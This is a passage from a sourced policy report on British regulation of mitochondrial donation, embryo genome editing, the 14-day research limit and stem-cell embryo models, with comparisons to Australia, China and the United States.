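Because of the delay, other patients had to decide whether to apply without knowing whether the treatment worked. According to KarmActive's *Eight Healthy Babies Born Using Three-Person DNA*, the Authority had approved 35 women by 1 July 2025, so it approved only three in the two years after May 2023. In November 2025 the chair of the Statutory Approvals Committee, Frances Flinter, told the Authority that applications for mitochondrial donation had risen since the papers came out. Some women had probably been waiting for the results. In August 2026 Liu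 Xia put the number of British babies born after the treatment at eight, the same as a year earlier.

Newcastle's licence requires it to offer to monitor the pregnancy and the child's health, but families can decline or drop out. All eight babies had a blood test at birth, whereas the team had results for only 10 of 18 in the embryo-testing group. McFarland and colleagues report an 18-month developmental assessment for just two of the eight. Their paper gives the oldest child's age as five, although newspapers at the time said about two. At either age, most of the effects that worry critics would not yet have appeared.

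The Authority can add conditions to a clinic's treatment licence, so it could require the clinic to report each year on every pregnancy and on how many families remain in contact. The reports would disclose nothing private, and they would show early if too many children were being lost to follow-up. Making treatment conditional on a promise of lifelong tests would put pressure on women who badly want a baby, and the promise could not bind the child.

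### Patients who go abroad

British law has also restrained people who want to use the technique to treat infertility. Some scientists and companies think that young mitochondria could improve older women's eggs, but two small studies without control groups offer little support. Liu reports that 3 of 19 women aged 36 to 39 gave birth in one study, and 1 of 30 women in the other. Clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas still sell the procedure to infertile patients, and one in Kyiv advertises packages from $7,400.

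*Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* (Costa-Borges and Wells, 2026) says that recent data raise doubts about whether the techniques reliably prevent disease. Nuno Costa-Borges runs a Barcelona company, Embryotools, and argues that the same procedure can improve egg development in infertile women. He therefore has an interest in the question, though the Newcastle results support the doubts about disease.

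No British clinic may offer the procedure for infertility, because the exception in the Act covers only serious mitochondrial disease. This limit comes close to durable restraint as defined earlier, since it has held since 2015 even though British embryologists can do the procedure and some patients would pay for it. But patients can still go abroad. UA.News' *Older women offered experimental MRT* summarises an investigation by the American health news site STAT, which began with a British couple who had spent tens of thousands of dollars seeking treatment abroad. Children conceived through treatment abroad may grow up in Britain without the monitoring that Newcastle offers.

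### Australia's trial

Australia is the only other country with a law that expressly regulates mitochondrial donation. Its parliament passed the Mitochondrial Donation Law Reform (Maeve's Law) Act in 2022, naming it after a girl with mitochondrial disease. The Act copies Britain's restriction to serious mitochondrial disease but allows the treatment in stages. A committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council issues licences, first for laboratory research and training and then for a clinical trial. Clinics can offer the treatment as ordinary care only if the government then makes further regulations.

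In Britain the treatment stays lawful for as long as the Authority keeps granting approvals, and ending it would require ministers to revoke the regulations or the Authority to change its policy. In Australia the permission ends with the trial unless somebody extends it, so disappointing results would be enough to halt the treatment. A trial also commits doctors in advance to the outcomes they will measure and report, which should prevent a long delay in reporting like Newcastle's. Children born from the treatment in Australia will be able to learn the donor's identity at 18, whereas those in Britain can ask at 16 only for non-identifying information about the donor.

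Australia's caution has taken time. Monash University in Melbourne won public funding for the trial in 2023, but in 2026 UA.News' *New UK data raise questions about MRT risks* reported that regulators and researchers were still preparing to launch it. Britain issued its first treatment licence just over two years after the votes in Parliament, following a decade of research. Mary Herbert, who helped to develop the technique in Newcastle, now leads a trial at Monash, so the Australian team starts with British experience of what can go wrong.

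## Genome editing, allowed in the laboratory and forbidden in pregnancy

Genome editing changes a cell's DNA at a chosen place. British law treats it much as it treated mitochondrial donation before 2015. Scientists with a research licence can edit human embryos, but anyone who places an edited embryo in a woman faces up to ten years in prison.

The most common editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, has two parts. A short RNA guide binds to a matching stretch of DNA, and an enzyme called Cas9 cuts both strands there. The cell rejoins the ends but often loses or adds a few letters of DNA, which usually disables the gene. Doctors use CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood-forming cells, and the patient's children do not inherit those changes. An edit to a one-cell embryo can reach every cell of the future body, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations could inherit it.

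In the 2008 Act, Parliament removed the ban on genetic changes that had forced the Newcastle mitochondrial team to appeal. According to HFEA's *Genome editing* (2017), laboratories have been able to apply for a licence to edit embryos for research since October 2009, about three years before scientists turned CRISPR into an editing tool.

### Niakan's application

Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, made the first British request to edit human embryos in September 2015, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application*. Chinese scientists had reported doing so that April. A few weeks before Niakan applied, the Academy and other research organisations had publicly supported further laboratory work on editing.

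Niakan applied to renew an existing licence with editing added. The Authority had first licensed her laboratory's project, R0162, in 2005, to derive stem cells from spare IVF embryos. According to the minutes and inspection report in HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016), she planned to disable genes one at a time and see how the embryo's development changed. She would start with OCT4, which was likely to matter, to prove that the method worked. She would then turn to genes that are active in early human embryos but not in mouse embryos. One of these, ARGFX, is also silent in every line of embryonic stem cells, so nobody could use those cells to study its role. Her team would practise on stem cells before using any embryos.

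Four members of the Authority met on 14 January 2016 to decide whether to renew the licence. Andy Greenfield, a mouse geneticist, chaired the committee. His deputy was Lee Rayfield, a Church of England bishop who had trained as an immunologist, and the others were Kate Brian, a journalist who writes about infertility, and Anita Bharucha. None declared a conflict of interest. Sarah Ellson, a solicitor at Fieldfisher, advised them that they did not have to renew the licence but would need to give fuller reasons if they departed from earlier decisions. The committee applied the same tests as it would to a new project.

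| Statutory test | The committee's finding |
|---|---|
| One project only | Met, though the project had several objectives |
| Suitable person responsible | Niakan had the qualifications, experience and character required |
| Suitable premises | Met, on the inspectors' advice |
| Necessary or desirable for a listed purpose | Met for three purposes: treating serious disease, understanding embryo development and treating infertility |
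| Human embryos necessary | Met, because mouse embryos develop differently and stem cells cannot reproduce every function of an embryo |
| No prohibited activity | Met, because nobody would place an edited embryo in a woman or keep one past the 14-day limit |

The test of necessity caused the most difficulty. One of the two peer reviewers could not support the research, doubting that the team would get enough normal embryos at the one-cell stage, when editing works best. The worry was reasonable, since over the previous three years the laboratory had received 736 embryos, thawed 367 and found 118 good enough to use. The committee replied that the doubt was about feasibility and should not affect its decision. That is a narrow reading of the Act, because embryos are not necessary for an experiment that cannot succeed. But Niakan had estimated how many embryos each stage of the project would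 need and would go on to the next only if the results justified it, which limited the waste if the reviewer was right.

The second reviewer suggested RNA interference, which reduces a gene's output without cutting the DNA. The committee preferred CRISPR because other studies had found it efficient and precise. That choice was defensible on the evidence available in 2016, but scientists later found damage from CRISPR that makes the reviewer's suggestion look stronger.

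The inspectors reported one major failing, which was that Niakan did not yet have a research ethics committee's approval for the editing work. The committee had told her to wait for the Authority, while the Authority's guidance expected ethics approval first. Ellson advised the members that they could adjourn or grant the licence with a condition. They renewed it for three years on condition that none of the new work began until the ethics committee had approved it and the Authority had seen the evidence. The health minister George Freeman later told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in UKPOL's *Robert Flello* (2016), that no statute requires ethics approval before the Authority grants a research licence.

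The committee also asked to see the project's annual returns and to decide any future application itself. The inspectors had noticed that an incubator in a shared room had no lock, and Niakan promised not to use it until it had one.

At her request, the committee deleted "surplus" from the phrase "human surplus embryos" in the project's title. But the licence covered only keeping, storing and using embryos, and the minutes record that creating them "did not, and would not" form part of the licensed work.

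Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, called the decision "a victory for level-headed regulation over moral panic", as Rappler reported. The Society for the Protection of Unborn Children objected that the research would kill every embryo it used (SPUC, 2016). That objection applies to nearly all embryo research, and Parliament had rejected it in 1990, so the committee had no power to accept it.

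### Why the law forbids transfer and not editing

An edited embryo is not a permitted embryo under the Act. Ministers used regulations to make an exception for mitochondrial donation, but they cannot do the same for edited embryos. Lord Prior, a health minister, confirmed in early 2016 that the Act allowed editing for research only and that there were "no plans to change this" (UKPOL's *Lord Alton of Liverpool* (2016) reproduces the answer).

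In the laboratory, an edited embryo has the same prospects as an unedited one, since the laboratory must dispose of both within 14 days. A mistake in the edit harms no future person, so someone who already accepts experiments that destroy embryos has little reason to object to editing in particular. In a pregnancy, the same mistake could affect a child for life and then the child's descendants. The Act's distinction protects the people who might be born, and it gives the edited embryo no more protection than any other research embryo. Opponents such as the Society find this perverse, because they think the embryo is the one being harmed.

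Allowing genome editing only in the laboratory also limits what research can show. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Laurie Zoloth, a scholar of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, who points out that nobody can test a pregnancy without "an actual pregnancy and a child". Laboratory work can therefore never fully show that a technique is safe, although it can show that one is too dangerous to use.

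### OCT4 and the damaged chromosomes

Niakan's team published its first results in 2017. HFEA's *Genome editing research shows value of embryo donation* describes how the researchers turned off a gene, OCT4, and compared the embryos with normal ones. Most of the embryos without it failed to form a proper blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells with a clump of stem cells inside, and even the cells that should have become placenta developed abnormally. Mouse embryos without the gene get further, forming the hollow ball but not the inner clump. The result supported the committee's reason for allowing the use of human embryos, since a mouse experiment would have given a different answer.

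Niakan's team later re-examined the chromosomes of embryos it had edited. In about a fifth of the samples, the cut had led to the loss or rearrangement of large pieces of the chromosome, and sometimes of all of it. Dietrich Egli's group at Columbia University in New York found similar damage in 2020 (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*). Very early embryos are bad at mending a cut through both strands of DNA. Niakan's team concluded that nobody should use this form of CRISPR to correct genes in embryos, according to the University of Cambridge, where she now works. Licensed research thus produced one of the strongest practical reasons for keeping the prohibition.

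### Base editing in 2026

Base editing, a newer method, avoids cutting both strands of the DNA. It uses a weakened Cas9 that nicks only one strand, joined to an enzyme that converts one DNA letter into another. Scientists had tried it on human embryos before, but a study led by Niakan was the first to use it to find out what a gene does in them (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, June 2026).

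The team chose its guide RNA by testing several in stem cells. It then injected a sperm and the base editor together into each donated egg, and changed a DNA letter that cells need to read the NANOG gene correctly. Of 28 embryos, 12 started to form blastocysts, about the usual proportion for IVF. Embryos in which both copies of the gene had changed could not form the cells that become the body but still made yolk-sac cells, whereas mouse embryos without the gene make neither type of cell.

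The safety results were encouraging but limited. The team checked 23 samples from five blastocysts and found no missing chromosome pieces at the sites it examined. It also sequenced ten other places where a computer had predicted the guide might act by mistake, and found unwanted edits in at most 0.15% of the DNA it read. The test could have missed errors outside those ten places.

The larger problem was incomplete editing. Of 46 samples taken from the outer layer of the blastocysts, 39 carried the edit, but only 17 had it in both copies of the gene throughout the sample. In the other 22, either only one copy had changed or the sample was a mosaic of edited and unedited cells. Incomplete editing makes laboratory results harder to interpret. It could also leave a baby with the disease in some organs, and a test on a few cells of the embryo would not reliably reveal this.

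Bower and colleagues name two research licences, R0162 and R0152. When the committee renewed R0162 in 2016, it said the project would not create embryos. Ten years later, the team fertilised eggs specifically for the experiment. The researchers do not say which licence allowed this, so either the Authority later widened R0162 or they relied on R0152. The change had a scientific reason, since injecting the editor along with the sperm produces fewer mosaic embryos. Creating embryos also solved the shortage of one-cell embryos that had worried the first peer reviewer.

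Creating embryos for research has been lawful under licence since 1991, so the team stayed within the limits. But Warnock's three dissenters had predicted that scientists would come to want embryos made to order, as the scientists on this project did. Some of the eggs came from patients who received £1,500 off their treatment or an extra cycle in return.

Egli's group at Columbia released its own study on 1 June 2026, before peer review. The team used base editing to alter two genes in newly fertilised eggs: PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, and HBG, which makes the form of haemoglobin babies have before birth. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) described this as correcting harmful variants, but Hunt, who interviewed Egli, reported that the team had introduced mutations into the genes. Hunt's account makes the work more controversial, because lowering a healthy embryo's future cholesterol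 is closer to enhancement than to treating an inherited disease.

The Columbia team found no major chromosome damage, but it found mosaic embryos and unintended edits. Some base editors stopped embryos from developing when delivered as high doses of RNA instructions, so the team switched to a ready-made protein. In its preprint, the team called clinical use "premature". When the paper came out in September, its lead author, Stepan Jerabek, gave a more basic reason for caution: "in order to edit a gene, you first have to damage DNA" (quoted in AZoLifeSciences, *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development*, 2026).

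### He Jiankui and the Chinese response

By then, edited children had been born in China. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that he had edited with CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the girls ran the risks of editing for very little benefit. The edits did not match the natural variant known to protect people, and at least one of the embryos appears to have been mosaic, meaning that its cells were not all edited alike. A third child was born the next year.

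In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Prosecutors had to use this general offence because health ministry rules from 2003 forbade clinics to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction but did not make it a crime. China amended its criminal law in 2021, and someone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can now go to prison for up to seven years.

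Britain had made it a specific crime to start a pregnancy with a genome-edited embryo nine years before He Jiankui's announcement. It also had inspectors and embryo records, whereas He's team had forged its ethics approval without anyone noticing. These controls would have made the same plan riskier in Britain, since a fertility clinic would have had to take part and falsify its records. The plan would still have been possible, because the clinic's staff might have kept quiet. Several scientists abroad knew about He's plans and did not alert the authorities. Nobody is known to have tried it in Britain, so the Authority's ability to catch them has not been directly tested.

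### The companies and the calls for a moratorium

Nearly all scientists condemned He Jiankui, but some investors later concluded that his mistake had been to go too early. By 2025, at least three American companies had formed to pursue heritable editing. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, and Bootstrap Bio, in California, said they wanted to prevent inherited disease. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It promised to spend years on laboratory research and to go no further if the technique proved unsafe.

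In most American states a private company can edit embryos in the laboratory without a licence, but a clause in the yearly federal budget blocks any clinical trial. Some companies have therefore looked abroad, including to Honduras and the United Arab Emirates.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members treat existing patients with edits that are not inherited, so they have an interest in avoiding a scandal that could turn the public against all gene editing, though that does not make their safety case wrong. In 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists had proposed a shorter moratorium that would have allowed laboratory research, as British law does.

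A moratorium has no inspectors to enforce it, and a company that has already decided to work abroad has little reason to obey it. A moratorium would add nothing to Britain's existing prohibition, which has no expiry date.

Four months before He's announcement, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics had taken a more permissive view. Williams reported in *Bioethics Council* that Karen Yeung, who chaired the Council's working group, said editing was "not morally unacceptable in itself". The group's conditions were that the edit should serve the welfare of the future child and should not increase disadvantage or division in society. The group did not recommend changing the law immediately, but it wanted the Authority to license each case if Parliament ever did change it.

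Few couples would need genome editing to avoid passing on a serious genetic disease. Most couples who carry one can have some embryos without it, which a clinic can find by testing. Editing would mainly help when every embryo will be affected, such as when both parents have the same recessive disease, like cystic fibrosis. Other couples might want it because testing leaves them with too few healthy embryos.

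### A lawful outlet or a preparation for repeal?

Supporters of licensing can argue that it protects the ban on using edited embryos in pregnancy. Scientists who can study editing lawfully have less reason to oppose the law or evade it, and they could lose their licences if they broke it. Critics can answer that the research makes repeal more likely, because each licensed project makes editing safer and more familiar, until the ban is the only remaining obstacle to using edited embryos in pregnancy.

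China's experience weakens the argument that lawful laboratory research serves as an outlet. Chinese scientists could lawfully edit embryos in the laboratory and were the first to do so, yet He Jiankui still used edited embryos to start pregnancies. The companies in the United States can also do this research lawfully, and they treat it as the first stage of a plan to produce babies. Permission to do research satisfies people who want knowledge, but it does little for someone who wants an edited child or wants to be the first to make one.

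Niakan's laboratory can use embryos only under a licence from the Authority, and a colleague who started an edited pregnancy would put all such research at risk. British embryologists therefore have good reason to support the prohibition and report anyone who breaks it. Private laboratories in America have no such licence to lose, so they lack this incentive.

Much of the more direct evidence for the preparation argument comes from scientists who favour the research. When the Authority approved Niakan's application in 2016, her Crick colleague Robin Lovell-Badge said the research would help to show whether heritable treatments were "practical and safe", according to NovaMedica's *Crick researchers get OK for gene editing on human embryos*. In 2026 he told Science Media Centre España that the NANOG work was relevant to heritable editing. Amander Clark, a stem cell biologist in Los Angeles,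 told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos for treatment was "a non-starter", and that the new work "restores the possibility".

In Progress Educational Trust's *Base editing in human embryos*, one of the NANOG paper's authors described leaving a citizens' jury wondering whether to use newer editing methods, then switching to base editing partly because it might one day help patients. Ordinary CRISPR, the author wrote, "would almost certainly have answered our biological questions about NANOG". The University of Cambridge, by contrast, said that such a study had not been possible before because the older method did too much damage. If the author is right, the hope of eventual treatment influenced the choice of technique in an experiment about how embryos develop. This was lawful, since the Authority can license research towards treatments for serious disease, and base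 editing also promised cleaner results. But using it on embryos to prevent inherited disease would mean starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so the choice fits the drift from research towards reproductive use that critics expect.

Still, research that helps the case for repeal can also supply reasons against it. Evidence from licensed embryos made heritable editing look more dangerous between 2017 and 2021, and has made it look less dangerous since June 2026. A ban on the research would have kept both findings from British scientists. It would not have stopped Egli, whose results would have reached Parliament anyway.

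Mitochondrial donation went from a research licence to a vote in Parliament in ten years. About as long has passed since Niakan's licence for genome editing, and no government has proposed legalising its use in pregnancy. This is partly because ministers would need a new Act, which takes longer and attracts more opposition than regulations. Editing also still produces mosaic embryos, so few doctors would use it even if it were legal, and the prohibition has not yet been tested by a method that British clinics were ready to offer.

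## The 14-day limit and embryo models made from stem cells

Unlike the ban on edited pregnancies, the 14-day limit is already under pressure. Since 2016 embryologists have kept human embryos alive for almost two weeks. Many want to grow them for longer, and the Authority has asked for the law to change. Other scientists have learned to use stem cells to grow structures that resemble embryos of two weeks or more, and the limit may not apply to these.

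### Reaching the thirteenth day

By about day 7 an embryo is ready to implant, and it soon collapses if it has nothing to attach to. In 1984 laboratories could not grow embryos beyond this stage, and they made little progress over the next three decades, according to HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2024), the papers for the meeting at which the Authority debated the 14-day limit.

In 2016 two teams, led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at the University of Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou at the Rockefeller University in New York, took human embryos through implantation in the laboratory. They used a culture medium that the Cambridge laboratory had developed with mouse embryos, and let spare IVF embryos attach to the bottom of the dish as they would to the lining of the womb. Without any maternal cells, the inner clump of cells rearranged itself into a flat disc, a cavity opened beside it, and the outer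 cells began to form the tissues of the placenta. Scientists had not known how far an embryo could develop in its second week without signals from the womb.

The researchers destroyed the embryos at day 12 or 13 to comply with the limit. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*, these two publications were the first to suggest that embryos could survive past the legal limit.

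The Cambridge team would have committed a crime by continuing, and could have lost its licence. Brivanlou's team faced no such law, because American federal law withholds public money from embryo research but does not forbid it. His team stopped because international guidelines required it, and universities and journals expected scientists to follow them. That one experiment suggests that a well-known professional rule can stop respectable scientists without a licensing body, at least for a while.

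A Chinese team later grew embryos to day 14 in a gel that helped them keep their shape, and saw what looked like the beginnings of the primitive streak. Scientists have also kept monkey embryos alive past day 20, long enough to form the streak and the beginnings of a nervous system. The Authority's scientific advisers said in October 2024 that nobody had yet cultured human embryos beyond 14 days. A PoliticsHome article says that doing so has become possible, and the monkey results make that likely, but the limit prevents anyone from testing it.

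### The guidelines of 2021

The International Society for Stem Cell Research is a professional body whose guidelines many universities, funders and journals follow. Until 2021 it prohibited embryo culture past 14 days, placing it in the same category as work it considers unsafe, unethical or scientifically pointless. According to HFEA's papers, the 2021 change allowed a specialised committee to approve such a project if the public in the country concerned broadly supported it, local law allowed it, the scientific aims justified the extra time, and the project used as few embryos as possible.

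The society changed its rule five years after scientists first came close to breaking it. The people the rule restrained, or their colleagues, had written it and could rewrite it. The guidelines no longer set a fixed day on which a scientist like Brivanlou must stop. The change had no effect in Britain, where an Act of Parliament sets the limit, and no team elsewhere has reported using the new freedom.

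### The Authority's case for 28 days

In November 2023 the Authority proposed changes to the 1990 Act that would give it more discretion to support new research and treatments. It wanted regular scrutiny by a parliamentary committee, so that nobody could accuse it of "writing its own rules". It named the 14-day limit as a subject for further work. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record that its scientific advisers had considered the limit on 7 October, along with embryo models and eggs and sperm grown from stem cells.

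The advisers agreed that there was a case for extending the limit, but not on what the new limit should be. They suggested that Parliament might allow small increases through regulations as the science progressed, with a reviewing committee setting the permitted time for each project. One member thought the whole discussion premature. The Authority then chose 28 days. The Progress Educational Trust (PET, 2024) reported that researchers would apply case by case to go beyond 14 days, and that nobody could go beyond 28.

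The reasons were mainly scientific. Embryologists call the third and fourth weeks a "black box" because they have so little material from that time. The organs begin to form then, many pregnancies fail, and faults in the heart and spine can arise. Most of what scientists know about living cells at this stage comes from rare specimens, such as one 16-to-19-day-old embryo donated after a termination. Growing embryos for longer might also show how the placenta goes wrong in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure late in pregnancy, and help researchers check the safety of mitochondrial donation.

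The Authority's staff also pointed to the success of earlier research. Among patients aged 18 to 34, the pregnancy rate for each fresh embryo transferred rose from 11% in 1991 to 42% in 2022. Embryo research, better drugs and better clinical practice all contributed. This rise is weak evidence for a longer limit, because the research that improved IVF concerned the first week of development.

They also had a competitive reason. Other countries were considering an extension, and the staff warned that British scientists might move abroad if Parliament delayed. Peter Thompson, the chief executive, said in a statement published by the HFEA that the change would help maintain Britain's position in science, while the special status of the embryo would "remain a guiding principle". A regulator that advises on the limits of research has a duty to say when they look out of date, but by appealing to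 national advantage, the Authority was arguing as a promoter of the research it regulates.

| Body | Human embryos | Embryo models |
|---|---|---|
| International Society for Stem Cell Research, 2021 | No fixed limit; special review after 14 days | Oversight according to the type of model |
| Health Council of the Netherlands, 2023 | 28 days, with case-by-case approval after 14 | 28 days |
| Advisory council of the French Biomedicine Agency, 2023 | Keep 14 days | The equivalent of 28 days for the more complete models |
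| Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, 2024 (9 of 15 members) | 28 days, with exceptions beyond | Not part of this proposal |
| The Authority, 2024 | 28 days, with case-by-case approval after 14 | Considered separately in January 2025 |

### Why 28?

There were two arguments for day 28 in particular. The first was that the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finishes closing at about that time, so embryologists could check the limit by examining the embryo as well as by counting days. The advisers warned, however, that nobody knows whether the neural tube would close on time in a dish. The second was that scientists can obtain some tissue from miscarriages and abortions after 28 days, which makes it less necessary to grow embryos in the laboratory beyond that point.

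According to the Authority's papers, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested a 28-day limit in the 1980s. However, the College suggested 17 days to Warnock's committee. The new proposal exceeds every limit the committee reported considering.

Thompson confirmed that any extension would mean removing or changing the Act's reference to the primitive streak. Warnock's committee gave the streak moral significance, but the closing of the neural tube has no comparable role in the argument for 28 days. Day 28 suits the Authority chiefly because researchers can then get material from another source, rather than because of anything about the embryo itself.

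The same reasoning could soon justify a later date. The Authority's staff acknowledged that scientists cannot use tissue from abortions and miscarriages to study how the placenta develops, and wrote that the faults behind pre-eclampsia may arise at any time between days 14 and 42. A researcher who wanted to study those faults in 2040 could quote the 2024 paper in support of a six-week limit. Nine members of the Norwegian board already want exceptions beyond 28 days. Some respondents to the Authority's consultation predicted that the limit would keep moving towards viability, and these details give their prediction more support than slippery-slope arguments usually have.

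### The case for staying at 14

The Authority's staff also set out the case against an extension. Scientists have made most of their discoveries about the first seven days of development and still have more to learn from the second week. Embryos grown in a dish to day 12 or 13 also differ in some ways from those in the womb. Their cells may cluster differently or include types that should not be there. If these faults get worse after day 14, researchers could use up donated embryos studying the effects of the dish rather than normal development.

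Supporters of a longer limit reply that culture methods have improved since 2016. PET adds that the limit discourages work on the second week, because projects that come near day 14 have trouble getting permission and funding. This would explain why so much of the second week remains unexplored. PET campaigns for a longer limit and offered no figures, but a scientist whose embryo might form a primitive streak on day 13 does have a reason to stop early.

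Some opponents worry that an embryo of three or four weeks might feel something. The Authority's staff answered in a paper that the cells present by day 28 are only the forerunners of a brain and heart, and that nobody has detected coordinated nerve signals before about 20 weeks. As far as anyone can tell, this resolves the worry about pain, but it may not satisfy people who care about other milestones. The paper's timeline shows the heart tube starting to pump blood before day 28, and many people would call that a heartbeat, even if embryologists might use another term.

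None of this changes the position of people who object to all destructive research on embryos, because they think the harm is the same on day 2 as on day 27. They have little reason to defend the 14-day limit except that it is the only limit there is.

### What the public thinks

Campaigners for a longer limit usually cite three pieces of evidence about public opinion, which measure different things. The most direct is a YouGov poll of 1,740 people for the BBC in January 2017. Of those polled, 48% favoured raising the limit to as much as 28 days, 19% wanted to keep it at 14, 10% wanted a complete ban on embryo research and the rest did not know. But the poll is nearly ten years old, and most respondents had probably never thought about the subject before.

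Ipsos surveyed over 2,000 adults for PET in 2022. According to figures the Authority's staff quoted, 41% supported embryo research, 18% opposed it, 24% were neutral and 13% did not know. Those answers concern embryo research in general. A person can support such research because it stops at day 14, so the survey does not show how many of the 41% would accept a longer limit.

The third was a series of discussions among 70 people in 2023. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a group of scientists who study early development, commissioned it with the government's Sciencewise programme. According to Science Focus' *Public supports 14 day embryo research limit extension*, each participant spent 15 hours on it and met scientists, ethicists and people who had donated embryos. Most came to support extending or modifying the rule in some way if regulation stayed strict. A minority opposed all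 embryo research, doubted the benefits or wanted donors to decide how long scientists could keep their embryos. The organisers' press release, *Public support for extending the 14-day rule on human embryo research* (2023), described the findings as an initial snapshot.

Seventy people are too few to measure national opinion, but the discussions show how views may develop once people know the details. The organisers also had an interest in the result. They seem to have tried to be fair, though even at a balanced event the hoped-for treatments are more vivid to participants than an embryo's moral claims. The Authority concluded that the public supports an extension under robust regulation. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that few people would strongly resist an extension if they trusted the regulator.

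### A delayed review and a stalled reform

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a larger review in early 2025, funded by the research charity Wellcome. It planned to examine the science and the ethics, hold a public dialogue and then compare policy options. The Council said in *Key Messages*, a June 2026 briefing, that it did not intend to advocate a particular outcome.

The dialogue had two parts, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule*. About 200 people, many from groups that medical research tends to overlook, took part in workshops, interviews and drop-in sessions. A Citizens' Summit then brought together more than 100 people from a random panel of 25,000 and paid them £540 each. The organisers wanted to understand people's reasons and did not hold a vote, so the dialogue will not produce a percentage for or against 28 days.

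In April 2026 the polling company Ipsos reported that the values people expressed in the two parts were closely aligned. The group overseeing the dialogue asked Ipsos to make sure the final report covered people who wanted a lower limit or none at all, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026). The Council first promised its findings for the summer of 2026 and then for the autumn, but neither its own report nor the dialogue's appears to have been published by early December. On 3 December the Council updated its *Public dialogue* page, which contains fictional conversations about three possible futures for the rule but no results.

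The government has not acted on the Authority's proposal either. In March 2025 a round table on embryo models at the Nuffield Council was cancelled because of a clash in a minister's diary (HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 12 March 2025* (2025)). The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's bills for the session, did not mention the Authority's proposed law reforms. Julia Chain, who chairs the Authority, called this disappointing (HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026)). Ministers have not adopted a 28-day limit or put one before Parliament.

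### Building an embryo without an egg

While the argument about embryos went on, scientists found another way to study the third and fourth weeks of development. A stem-cell-based embryo model is a structure grown from pluripotent stem cells that imitates part or all of an early embryo. The stem cells can come from an embryo destroyed years ago, or be made from an adult's skin cells by Yamanaka's method. Researchers treat batches of them with different chemicals, so that some start to become placenta or yolk sac and others start to become the body, and then mix the batches. Under the right conditions, the cells arrange themselves roughly as they would in an embryo.

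Some models imitate only part of an embryo. In 2020 Naomi Moris, then at Cambridge, and her colleagues described human gastruloids, which develop a front-to-back body axis but have no brain and no tissue that could form a placenta. Within three days of starting to form, they show patterns of gene activity like those of an embryo at about three weeks. Others imitate a whole embryo. In 2021 two teams made human blastoids, which resemble a blastocyst at day 5 or 6. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's laboratory in Israel grew models that had a disc, a yolk sac and early placental tissue and looked much like a 14-day embryo.

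These models resemble embryos less closely than they appear to in photographs. Only a few percent of Hanna's aggregates formed properly, and he had to pick those out. Scientists in Shanghai put blastoids made from monkey cells into eight female monkeys. Three showed signs of early pregnancy, but none of the pregnancies lasted. Mouse models have developed a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain, but then stopped developing. When British scientists wrote a code for this research in 2024, nobody had reported a live birth from an embryo model of any species.

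Scientists can make embryo models in large numbers, without donors, and alter one gene at a time. Opponents of a longer limit argue that models could make one unnecessary, and the French advisers kept the 14-day limit for embryos partly because they were willing to let researchers grow models to the equivalent of 28 days. But scientists cannot tell whether a day-20 model is accurate without comparing it with a real day-20 embryo, which the Authority's staff gave as a reason to extend the limit. A few embryos might be enough to check a model that could then be used in thousands of experiments, and this would favour a few exceptional licences over general permission.

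### Does the 1990 Act cover them?

An embryo model does not start with an egg, so the Act covers it only if it is an embryo in the ordinary sense. Under the Law Lords' reasoning in the cloning case, a model that was complete enough would be an embryo, and growing it without a licence would be a crime. No court has considered this question, and laboratories have so far treated today's models as outside the Act.

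If that is right, none of the Act's protections apply to embryo models. Scientists can work on them without a research licence, inspections or a 14-day limit, and the rule that only permitted embryos may be placed in a woman does not cover them. No respectable doctor would place a model in a woman, and a pregnancy would almost certainly fail, but the Act was meant to settle such matters without relying on doctors' good sense.

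Australia's legal definition of an embryo is broader. It includes anything with a human genome that begins organised development by any process and could reach the primitive streak. In 2021, Australia's licensing committee decided that the blastoids a Melbourne team had just made were legally embryos, so the work needed a licence. The definition prevents gaps, but it puts a cluster of reprogrammed skin cells under the same rules as a couple's frozen embryo.

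Counting days does not work for models either, because a model has no day of fertilisation to count from. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* recalls that Mary Warnock later defended the number in her committee's rule on the ground that "everyone can count up to 14". But Hanna's model reached the equivalent of day 14 after about eight days in culture, and a gastruloid passes that point within a week. The British limit also stops research when the primitive streak appears. That part could apply to a fast-growing model, because an observer can look for a streak however old the structure is. The Authority's 28-day proposal would remove or change the wording about the streak.

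### The voluntary code

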